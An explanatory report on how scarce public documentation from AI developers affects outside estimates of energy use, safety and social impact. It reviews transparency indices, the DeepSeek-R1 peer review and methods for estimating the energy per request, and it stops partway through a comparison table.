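# Whether scarce public documentation hampers the assessment of AI's energy use, safety and social impact

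## What outside assessment is and what it needs from developers

Outside assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is the evaluation of an AI system by people outside the company that built it. Academics, journalists, non-profit testers, regulators and large customers all do some of it. They want to know how much energy a system uses, how safe it is, and how it affects the people and societies that use it. They work mostly from the product itself and whatever the company has chosen to publish.

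Often that is not enough even for a simple question, such as how much electricity ChatGPT uses in a year. OpenAI, its developer, publishes no such total, but it has released two numbers that seem to be enough to calculate one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has put the average query at 0.34 watt-hours (a watt-hour, or Wh, is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour), and the company has given a count of 2.5 billion queries a day. Multiplied out, that is about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours) a year. Yet Electronics Media's *AI's Power Demand* includes an outside estimate that comes to about 22 TWh a year, some 70 times as much. Nearly all of the gap comes from the energy per query. The outside estimate uses 3.2 billion queries a day, not much above OpenAI's count, but its total implies about 19 Wh for each.

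The high figure is very probably wrong. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky's guide from the research institute Epoch AI, puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The low figure is uncertain too, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what an "average query" covers. The whole sector is easier to estimate than this one product. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* gives 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, based on International Energy Agency data. Answering ChatGPT queries would account for 0.2% of that on the low figure and 14% on the high one.

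In November 2026 OpenAI pledged to publish the water and power use of its US data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. The figures should help people who live near the sites, but they won't show how much energy ChatGPT uses. A site's electricity meter does not separate one product's use from another's, or the power used to answer queries from the power used to build new models.

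### The main terms

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the product built around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests, so the systems that qualify change as the field advances. The developer is the company or institution that trains the model and usually also runs it.

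Training means building a model by using data to adjust the very large set of numbers (parameters) that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky puts training a recent frontier model at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and answering one chatbot message at around 10<sup>14</sup>. One training run therefore takes about as many calculations as answering a trillion messages, which is a little over a year of ChatGPT traffic at 2.5 billion queries a day. The energy of a single request in watt-hours (Wh) is the power of the equipment in watts multiplied by the seconds it runs, divided by 3,600. Equipment that draws 100 watts for 12 seconds uses 0.33 Wh.

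With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and measure its energy use. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders reach it only through a website or a programming interface. They can run black-box tests, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that open weights do not make a developer transparent in every respect. The parameters don't show where the training data came from, for example.

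First-party evidence comes from the developer and third-party evidence from someone independent of it, though independence is a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outsiders access to non-public material under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Most first-party evidence on safety reaches the public in a system card, the document a developer issues with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some appears as a preprint, a research paper that its authors post without waiting for peer review. In peer review, independent experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. This is a weaker filter for this subject than it sounds, because reviewers judge what the authors wrote and have no more access to a company's servers than any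 other reader.

Disclosure can be public or limited to a regulator or chosen evaluator, and people who want more of it disagree about which kind matters more. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can never be enough, because many safety details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors with deep access who publish their conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues would often put public disclosure first, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to be the first to notice harm. Both could be right about different things, since an auditor can inspect a security system that it would be foolish to describe in public, but examines only what its contract covers.

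### Three shortages that people run together

Complaints about secrecy in AI tend to mix up a missing fact, a missing method and a missing check.

As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions or published a sustainability report, though both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). When developers don't publish such data, poorly supported estimates can spread instead. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied the 0.3 Wh per search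 that Google had given in a 2009 blog post by ten. Alphabet's chairman had no connection with OpenAI, and web search in 2009 ran on quite different technology. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues read, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the "ten times" claim.

Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh per query, but BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* points out that he did not show the calculation. He also did not say what kinds of query went into the average or give the measurement boundary, meaning the equipment and activities that the figure includes. It might cover only the processors, or also the cooling and the network. Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh includes a share of model development, so the two numbers could both be correct.

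The word "average" matters just as much. A few very long requests can use most of the energy, which leaves the median (the middle request) far below the mean. Only the mean gives a correct total when multiplied by the number of requests. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models AI use at Australian universities. In that model, the 10% of requests that used the most energy accounted for about 60% of the electricity. Estimating an institution's total from one median figure could be wrong by a factor of two to six. OpenAI could state in one sentence whether Altman's figure is a true mean over everything ChatGPT does. If it is, much of this problem goes away for his figure.

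Independent measurement is the hardest check to supply. Google has published a figure of 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini models, along with a detailed method. Outsiders can follow the reasoning and object to parts of it, but they cannot repeat the measurement because the machines belong to Google. Someone independent would need access to the meters, however much more documentation Google published.

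### The argument and how to test it

The case that scarce documentation hampers outside assessment rests on three premises:

1. Public, independently checked documentation of frontier systems is scarce.
2. Outside assessment depends on that documentation.
3. Other evidence does not make up for its absence.

If all three hold, the scarcity hampers assessment. Each of them could fail, and for some subjects one of them probably does.

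The evidence so far suggests that developers seldom publish the important facts, explain their methods and let others check them. Luccioni and colleagues looked at the 20 most-used language models on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many developers' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text the platform processed went through models with no environmental disclosure, not even the indirect kind that would allow an estimate. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, read 186 developers' release reports and found that coverage of social impact was sparse and that reporting on environmental impact and bias was declining. Google's energy method and OpenAI's new pledges show that public documentation can increase, so any claim that it is scarce should state the date it applies to.

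Assessors can reach sound conclusions on some questions without any documentation. For example, a doctor can find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by testing it. Assessing energy use seems to depend much more on documentation. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, even the International Energy Agency's report quotes company figures from Google and Altman, alongside benchmarks that measured only the processors' energy use. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) compares 39 models for use in German public administration and estimates their energy use with EcoLogits, a tool that relies on a model's parameter count and the length of its answers. Where a developer had not disclosed the parameter count, the comparison used the tool's own assumptions.

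Another objection is that the information assessors need may not have to be published. If Brundage and colleagues are right that public documents could never support a serious safety judgement, private access would be enough, and the concern would be a shortage of access rather than of public documentation.

The claim that nothing else makes up for the loss is the most open of the three. Substitute evidence that proves accurate when checked counts against it. *MÖVE* (2026), another benchmark for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits estimates with metered energy in 31 runs of four open-weight models and found a median ratio of measured to estimated energy of 0.9. That is impressive for a tool that takes no measurements from the hardware, but EcoLogits had the correct parameter counts for these models. For closed models it starts from guesses, and the 0.9 ratio is little evidence of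 how accurate those guesses are.

*This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) uses the time a model takes to respond as a stand-in for energy use. It compares models from the French developer Mistral, accessed over the internet, with counterparts run on local machines. In *AI Electricity Use*, the economist John Quiggin instead starts from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which put the cost of answering queries at about $8 billion.

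The most direct way to settle the matter is to take a judgement that outsiders made without the documents and compare it with what later disclosure, or someone's privileged access, showed. The error can then be:

- **small**, if correcting it would not change anyone's conclusion;
- **large but bounded**, if it would change the conclusion but its size has a known limit;
- **unknown**, if nothing has come out to compare with, or what came out is too vague to use.

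If the errors in an assessment are small, missing documents do little more than make extra work for assessors. Large errors hamper assessment, and errors of unknown size arguably hamper it more, because nobody can tell how far to trust the result.

Energy per ChatGPT query is an example of this comparison. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It had to guess the model's size, which *How much energy does ChatGPT use* puts at roughly 200 billion parameters and likely between 100 and 400 billion. Altman later gave a figure of 0.34 Wh, so Epoch AI's error looks small. The 3 Wh that newspapers repeated looks about nine times too high, although some of that gap may be real improvement because models changed between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT's yearly total remains in the unknown class.

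A disclosed figure may lack a stated method or a check, as Altman's does, so an estimate's agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement with a metered measurement. Developers also choose what to disclose and have more reason to publish numbers that make them look good, so the cases that can be checked may not resemble the rest.

### What assessors need, and who has it

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might use, from a model's internal workings to board meeting minutes. Reuel and colleagues name four subjects that only developers can report on with authority: the origin of training data, the labour of content moderators, financial costs, and the infrastructure used for training. Developers first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research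 Priorities* (2026). During that period, outsiders have no access to the models and cannot run even black-box safety tests.

| To judge | An assessor needs | Does only the developer hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Model size, hardware, and how many requests each machine handles at once | Yes; for open-weight models the size is public |
| Energy | Number, length and type of requests across all users | Yes |
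| Energy | Electricity and water use of a whole data centre | No; the site's operator and suppliers have it too |
| Safety | The released product's answers to test prompts | No |
| Safety | Versions without safeguards, and the model's internal workings | Yes, unless the model is open-weight |
| Safety | Exact test conditions and full results, including bad ones | Yes, apart from tests by outsiders |
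| Safety | Behaviour of models in use only inside the company | Yes |
| Social impact | Bias and harmful content in answers | No |
| Social impact | Who uses the system, how much and for what | Mostly; hosting platforms and surveys supply part |
| Social impact | Origin of training data, and working conditions of data labellers and moderators | Yes, together with its contractors |

Nobody has recorded some of the information that an assessor of social impact wants. The Singapore document describes the societal effects of frontier AI as diffuse and difficult to study. A developer's records can show that a student asked a chatbot for essay help every week for a year, but even if published in full, they would not show whether the student learned to write.

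## Listing what developers publish

Developers publish some of the facts that only they can supply, and an assessor's first job is to find out which. This takes time because developers scatter them over system cards, technical reports, blog posts, code repositories and privacy policies. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation they read. Information about using a model appeared under 97 of them.

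The most careful inventory is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities have compiled three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers build products on, and every frontier system contains one. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which came out in December 2025 and is still the latest edition a year later.

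### How to compile an inventory

Wan and colleagues wrote their 100 questions before collecting any answers. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (data, computing power, labour, money), 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover what happens after release. Each question has a written standard for earning a point. For training energy, for example, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, explain how it got the figure, and say whether it includes failed runs and experiments or only the final run.

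They then chose one model per company, its flagship as of May 2025. Pooling everything a developer has published can make each of its models look better documented than it is.

The team asked 23 companies to fill in a report, and seven did. For six of the others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team searched public documents and wrote the report itself. It also had an AI agent run the same searches. On average, the agent found extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material that people had found on 8. It was good at finding facts scattered over many web pages but poor at finding them in long technical documents. Some of what it returned only looked relevant, so people had to check all of it.

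Two team members scored all 1,300 answers independently and agreed on 89.4% of them, differing on 138. Some agreement is expected by chance, because most of the initial answers were "no". Two people awarding points at random at the initial average rate, about 31%, would agree 57% of the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly three quarters of the way from that level to perfect agreement, which is good for judgements of this kind.

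Each company then had a week to respond to its scores, and many later exchanged emails and held meetings with the team. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average. An assessor who works only from public documents is likely to miss a lot.

### What the 2025 edition found

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. The table gives each company's total and the share of points it earned on three subjects that matter for energy, safety and social impact.

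| Company and model | Total | Compute | Risks | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 22% | 60% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 11% | 20% | 0% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 11% | 40% | 20% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0% | 60% | 20% |
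| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 44% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **40.69** | **26%** | **32%** | **25%** |

(Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's total as 43 in one place and 46 in another, and Meta's as 28 and 31. Only the higher numbers reproduce the published average.)

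IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs raise the averages, though they sell mainly to businesses and are not known for the frontier models that this subject is mostly about. Without them, the average total is about 30. The average for "compute", which covers the calculations, hardware, energy and water that go into building a model, drops from 26% to 12% without IBM and Writer. The only compute information that most companies disclose is whose computers they used. Ten of the 13 disclose nothing about the energy and water used in training or the carbon emitted.

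Twelve companies published results from tests of what their model can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of risk tests when they released their model. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training can answer from memory, so readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects ability.

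Companies most often publish documents that customers and lawyers want anyway. All 13 publish terms of use, a change log and a list of prohibited uses.

### How much of the fall since 2024 is real

The average in 2024 was 58. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), put the drop in its headline but cautioned that the criteria had changed. The list of companies and the way the team obtained its answers had also changed.

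Most of the 17-point fall in the headline average comes from the change in which companies were scored. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the Stanford research centre that hosts the project, nine companies appear in both editions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than 10 each. On average, the nine lost between 5 and 6 points. The rest of the fall comes from replacing five companies that had averaged more than 60 in 2024 with four newcomers that averaged about 22.

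Even those 5 or 6 points come from comparing answers to different questions. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. 55 were new, and the team reworded, split or merged the other 36. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier. For example, a company had to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. I guess that the changes lowered scores overall, but measuring their effect would require scoring the 2024 reports again on the 2025 questions.

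The way the team got its answers changed too. In 2023 it found all of them itself, and the average score was 37. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, and the average was 58. In 2025 seven of the 13 companies did, and the average was 41. The reports written by companies that year averaged 54 points, and those written by the team averaged 25. Authorship does not explain the whole gap, because the companies that wrote their own reports also did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as a change log or downloadable weights. The companies that did not write their own seem to be more secretive in general.

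According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company told the team it was too busy.

The better evidence of decline is in the answers themselves, where some companies stopped giving facts that they had given for an earlier model:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. It had also described in some detail how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4, and the system card for o3 has much less on this.
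- AI21 Labs had published the size of its training data and the compute, energy and carbon that training took. For its next flagship it published none of these.
- Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report either.

Some of the apparent withdrawals are weaker examples. Mistral lost a point for open weights because its flagship was now a closed model, which is a change of product. Meta lost one because it gave the type of chip used for Llama 4 but not the number. However, it also gave the total chip time, 7.38 million hours, and each chip's peak power, which are more useful for estimating energy use than the number of chips.

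OpenAI and Meta, two of the most widely used developers, became less open about their newest models. The evidence for a general collapse in disclosure is poor, since the average score of the six companies in all three editions rose by about 7 points between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of AI21 Labs and Amazon. The evidence that disclosure is low is much stronger than the evidence for a trend.

### What a point is worth

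A developer can earn some points without disclosing the information they cover. If it rents its computers and cannot find out how much energy they used, it gets the point for training energy by stating what it doesn't know and why. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer usually gets the point for explaining that. This is fair to a developer that can't provide the information, but it can mislead an assessor who reads only the scores.

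Writer scored 100% on usage data and IBM 80%. Yet both companies sell to businesses that run the models for their own purposes, and both told Wan and colleagues that they lack key information about how much those customers use the models and for what. The team found no company that gives detailed statistics on the amount of use. Readers therefore cannot estimate total energy use by multiplying energy per request by the number of requests, either for Writer or for Google, which scored zero.

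DeepSeek got no point for training compute because it never stated the number of calculations. But it did publish the type of chip and the hours of chip time, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Index's file on the company, acknowledges that an outsider could estimate the number from these.

An assessor's own inventory should therefore distinguish between information that the developer states, information that outsiders can work out, and information that the developer says it doesn't have. It should also record refusals separately from silence, since a refusal suggests that the information exists and that somebody could ask for it. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information, and Google acknowledged withholding information on 30. A developer that submits a report may still not explain what it leaves out. OpenAI wrote its own, but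 in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entry on how it tells users that their data goes into training is "Not disclosed".

### Why another inventory puts xAI near the top

The *AI Transparency Atlas* appeared in the same month as the Index, but its scores are very different. Mamirov and colleagues give xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic around 80%, while in the Index xAI ties for last place with 14 points.

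The two teams weight subjects differently. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but only 1% to energy and none to data on how much people use a model. About 14% goes to items that almost any product page contains, such as the model's name, version, release date, inputs and outputs. The card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, so it suits this marking scheme well.

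Differences in weighting can't explain the whole gap. The Index found no published information on Grok 3's risks or on the steps xAI had taken in the model to reduce them. With those findings, xAI could hardly score much above half on the Atlas scheme, even with full marks on everything else. Either xAI published much more later in 2025 or the Atlas standard is easier to meet.

Both are probably true. The Index covers Grok 3, the flagship in May 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed Grok 4.1, whose card dates from November. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models read search results and vote on whether each item was detailed, mentioned or absent. In their scheme, a detailed description of a safety test earns full marks, whereas the Index has separate points for the code and prompts, and for naming outside testers. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, but Mamirov and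 colleagues give no comparison with human scorers. Such a comparison would be useful because the Index team's agent often returned material that only looked relevant.

The Atlas is still useful for finding gaps within safety documentation. Tests for deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety each carry 4 points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. A total score from either team is little help to someone who needs one particular fact, and the Atlas total is close to irrelevant for energy.

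### What peer review added for DeepSeek-R1

Neither team checked whether the companies' answers were true. A scorer can confirm that IBM has published a figure for training energy without knowing whether it is right. Peer review is supposed to help with this, and DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known leading model to have gone through it. DeepSeek released R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, with a preprint in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September.

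Wan and colleagues did their initial scoring for the Index in July and August, before the *Nature* paper came out, but settled the final scores between September and December. Stanford CRFM's file on DeepSeek cites the paper's supplement, so the scores include what DeepSeek had disclosed by the end of the review.

Several of the facts in that file come from the *Nature* version. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and about 80 hours on R1. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to create about 800,000 training examples. It described the training data of the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, as web pages and e-books, and acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may have volunteered some of these details, so the reviewers may not deserve credit for all of them.

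DeepSeek also gave a cost of $294,000, and readers can work out what that covers from the other published figures. The chip time adds up to about 147,000 hours, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek had assumed for its earlier model. The figure is therefore a notional rent for the chips in the last stage of development. It leaves out staff, data and the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had put at $5.6 million on the same assumption. Anyone who took $294,000 as the price of building R1 would understate the cost of chip time alone by a factor of about 20.

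Five of DeepSeek's 32 points in the Index rest at least partly on details from the *Nature* version. These points concern training data and computing, and they help explain why DeepSeek came third on compute. DeepSeek still did not disclose the energy and water used in training, the carbon emitted, the mix of languages in the data, the pay and location of the people who labelled it, or the overlap between training and test data. It also did not release the code and prompts for its capability tests.

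DeepSeek scored one point out of five (20%) on risks, for listing the risks it had considered. To earn the point for risk tests, a developer has to publish the results when it releases the model, so a peer-reviewed article published eight months later cannot earn it. That rule is reasonable, because by then people have been using the model for eight months. DeepSeek scored 0% on usage data, and peer review was unlikely to help there because scientific papers don't normally report who uses a product.

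The delay would be a problem for other developers too. *Model Cards*, a collection by Free Systems, lists OpenAI cards for five new models between February and September 2026.

If peer review had taken as long as it did for R1, a journal article on the February model would have appeared after all four of its successors. Peer review can establish how a developer built a model and whether its reported results are plausible, but customers and regulators will have to make decisions about the current model without it.

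### Disclosure in 2026

The models in the Index are now well out of date, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 2025 finding without new scores. The evidence published since then is mixed.

Training compute has become harder to find out. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for it, and that many of those without one are the newest leading models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) checks the leading models and finds none whose developer has reported the number. Almost all of those from the past year lack even an outside estimate. Existing estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. The highest in the database is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the true number could be anywhere from 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>28</sup>.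 Ritchie points out that the companies already know the number, because they need it for reports to regulators, and could publish it the same day.

Some developers have since published more. Anthropic, which had scored 0% on compute, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, with a snapshot of how it divides its computing power between activities. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor this and other measures from inside the company. xAI, which had scored nothing on training data, has published the summary of Grok 4.5's training data that European law requires. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard welcomes the chance to compare developers but notes that the official size bands are so wide that very different models fall in the same one.

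Developers of open-weight models also publish too little about their training data. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Developers still publish documentation. Free Systems lists 28 model cards from nine laboratories between April 2025 and September 2026, and the one for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words, though length is a poor guide to content. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, which draws on more than 150 documents to track 13 organisations, describes uneven progress in public reporting on models' effects and a shift by developers towards sharing information privately.

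None of these sources counts research papers, so they don't show whether the laboratories publish less science than they used to. A company could publish more papers every year and still withhold the size of its flagship model. Such details matter more to an outside assessor than the number of papers, and most frontier developers publish almost nothing about compute and usage.

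## Estimating the energy of a single request

Most developers of closed models don't publish a model's size or how they run it, so outsiders have to estimate how much energy a request uses. They calculate it from a guessed size and typical hardware, measure an open-weight model that they think is similar, or time the commercial service and work back from its speed. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Google each released a figure, and the better earlier estimates for a short text request turned out to be close to these. Estimates for reasoning models and long agent tasks differ widely, and the two disclosures are little help in choosing between them.

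### Calculating from model size and hardware

A language model writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Producing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a 500-token answer (about 400 words) therefore needs

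2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10<sup>14</sup> operations.

The next step is to work out how long a chip needs for that. Epoch AI, whose February 2025 estimate for GPT-4o uses these numbers, assumed Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform at most 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Chips that answer requests get nowhere near their peak, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed 10% utilisation, or about 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time. (In reality a server works on many answers at once and each takes longer, but this is one answer's share.) The chip can draw up to 1,500 W, including its part of the server and the cooling. Epoch AI took 70% of that as the average:

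1,050 watts × 1 second ÷ 3,600 = 0.29 Wh.

Epoch AI had to guess five things that OpenAI knows: the number of active parameters, the average answer length, the type of chip, the utilisation and the power draw. It had some evidence for each guess.

Its evidence for utilisation came from market prices. Anyone can host the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, so competition should keep the price of running it close to cost. Generating a million tokens takes about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A fully used H100, rented at $2 an hour, would do that for 22 cents, but hosts charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of peak. That peak is for 8-bit arithmetic, twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed above, so 6% of it is about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, close to Epoch AI's assumption. Any profit in the price would mean higher utilisation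 and less energy per answer.

The table changes the inputs while holding power at 1,050 W, although a busier chip would draw somewhat more.

| Active parameters | Answer length | Utilisation | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 500 tokens | 10% | 0.29 Wh |
| 50 billion | 500 tokens | 10% | 0.15 Wh |
| 400 billion | 500 tokens | 10% | 1.2 Wh |
| 100 billion | 2,000 tokens | 10% | 1.2 Wh |
| 100 billion | 500 tokens | 5% | 0.58 Wh |
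| 100 billion | 500 tokens | 30% | 0.10 Wh |
| 50 billion | 250 tokens | 20% | 0.04 Wh |
| 200 billion | 1,000 tokens | 5% | 2.3 Wh |

The estimates in the last two rows differ by a factor of 64, although each input is only double or half its value in the first row. All three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Under alternative assumptions, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 0.1 to 4 Wh.

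The formula also leaves out the energy needed to process the user's input, which is negligible for a typed question but not for an uploaded document. Epoch AI estimates that a request with 10,000 tokens of input uses around 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens (about 200 pages) almost 40 Wh.

An assessor can avoid guessing the utilisation by using published speed tests. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues did this in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), using Nvidia's figures for how many tokens a second a fully loaded server produces with various open-weight models. They divided the server's power by that speed, multiplied by the length of the answer and added the data centre's overhead. They repeated this for 10,000 simulated requests, varying answer length, power draw and overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was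 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. All the authors work for Microsoft, but they used only public data, so an outsider could have done the same. The researchers still had to assume that closed frontier models behave like open-weight models of that size.

### Measuring an open-weight model instead

In 2025 reporters at *MIT Technology Review* asked the main developers about their energy use. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team all refused to share useful numbers, so the reporters turned to Meta's open-weight Llama models. The reporters gave figures of 114 joules (0.03 Wh) per response for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh) for the 405-billion-parameter version.

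The measured values were 57 and 3,353 joules, according to Futurism, and the reporters doubled them to allow for cooling and other needs. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of such methods, explains that the doubling assumes the chips use about half of a server's power. Google later found that its own total was 1.72 times the energy its AI chips used, so doubling would overestimate Google's total by only about 16%.

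The number of requests the server handles at once matters much more. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory. If it works on 50 answers together (a batch), it can fetch many of the parameters once and use them for several answers, which reduces the energy per answer. A test that runs one request at a time misses this saving.

AI Energy Score, a project of Hugging Face and Salesforce, tests models in that way to compare them on equal terms. It measured an average of 1.72 Wh per request for Llama 3.1 70B. Version 3.0 of ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that tries to imitate a busy commercial server, measured a median of 0.04 Wh for the same model. The AI Energy Score figure may be fine for ranking models, but it is a poor guide to how much energy a commercial service uses.

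Benchmark results also change between versions. The *MIT Technology Review* figures came from ML.ENERGY, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was 0.93 Wh before doubling. Version 3.0 of the benchmark gave 0.21 Wh for the same model, so the difference must come from how the testers ran the model and what they asked it.

To estimate the energy use of ChatGPT or Claude from measurements of an open-weight model, an assessor needs to know which open-weight model is most similar, as well as the system's hardware, numerical precision and typical batch size. Only the developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model, knows these things.

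### Working back from a service's speed

Anyone can time a commercial service, and Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy of a request from public speed tests of 30 models, many of them closed. They added the wait for the first token to the time the service took to write the rest, then multiplied the total by the request's share of the server's power and by the data centre's overhead.

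Jegham and colleagues' estimate combines measured response times with a guess at each request's share of the server's power. They assumed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models each run on an eight-chip server that draws up to 10.2 kW and handles eight requests at once. Allowing for chips that draw less than their maximum, each request uses roughly 6% to 7% of the server's full power, or about 730 W with overhead. At that power, their figure of 0.42 Wh for a 300-token answer from GPT-4o corresponds to about two seconds of processing.

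They chose a batch size of eight as the midpoint of a range from 4 to 16, because most services start to answer within a second and earlier studies had found such delays at those batch sizes. The GPT-4o figure would double to 0.84 Wh with a batch of 4 and halve to 0.21 Wh with a batch of 16. If OpenAI managed a batch of 64 at the same speed, the figure would be about 0.05 Wh. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart by timing the service.

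The hardware was also uncertain. GPT-4o mini answered more slowly through OpenAI than through Microsoft's cloud, and more slowly than the larger GPT-4o, so Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was running it on older A100 chips. They therefore estimated that a short request uses 0.42 Wh on either model. They may be right about the chips, but heavier traffic or larger batches could also slow a service.

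### How far the methods disagree

A fourth approach scales one developer's disclosed figure to other models. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (Pachot and Petit, 2026) starts from Google's 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt and adjusts it for each model's assumed size and the length of the request. It estimates that GPT-4o mini uses 0.016 Wh per request, one twenty-seventh of Jegham and colleagues' figure, even though the paper's standard request is longer than theirs. OpenAI has not published the model's size or hardware, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is more accurate.

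It is tempting to conclude that developers need only publish the size of their models. But estimates for Llama 3.1 70B, whose size everyone knows, differ even more:

| Source | Method | Wh per request |
|---|---|---|
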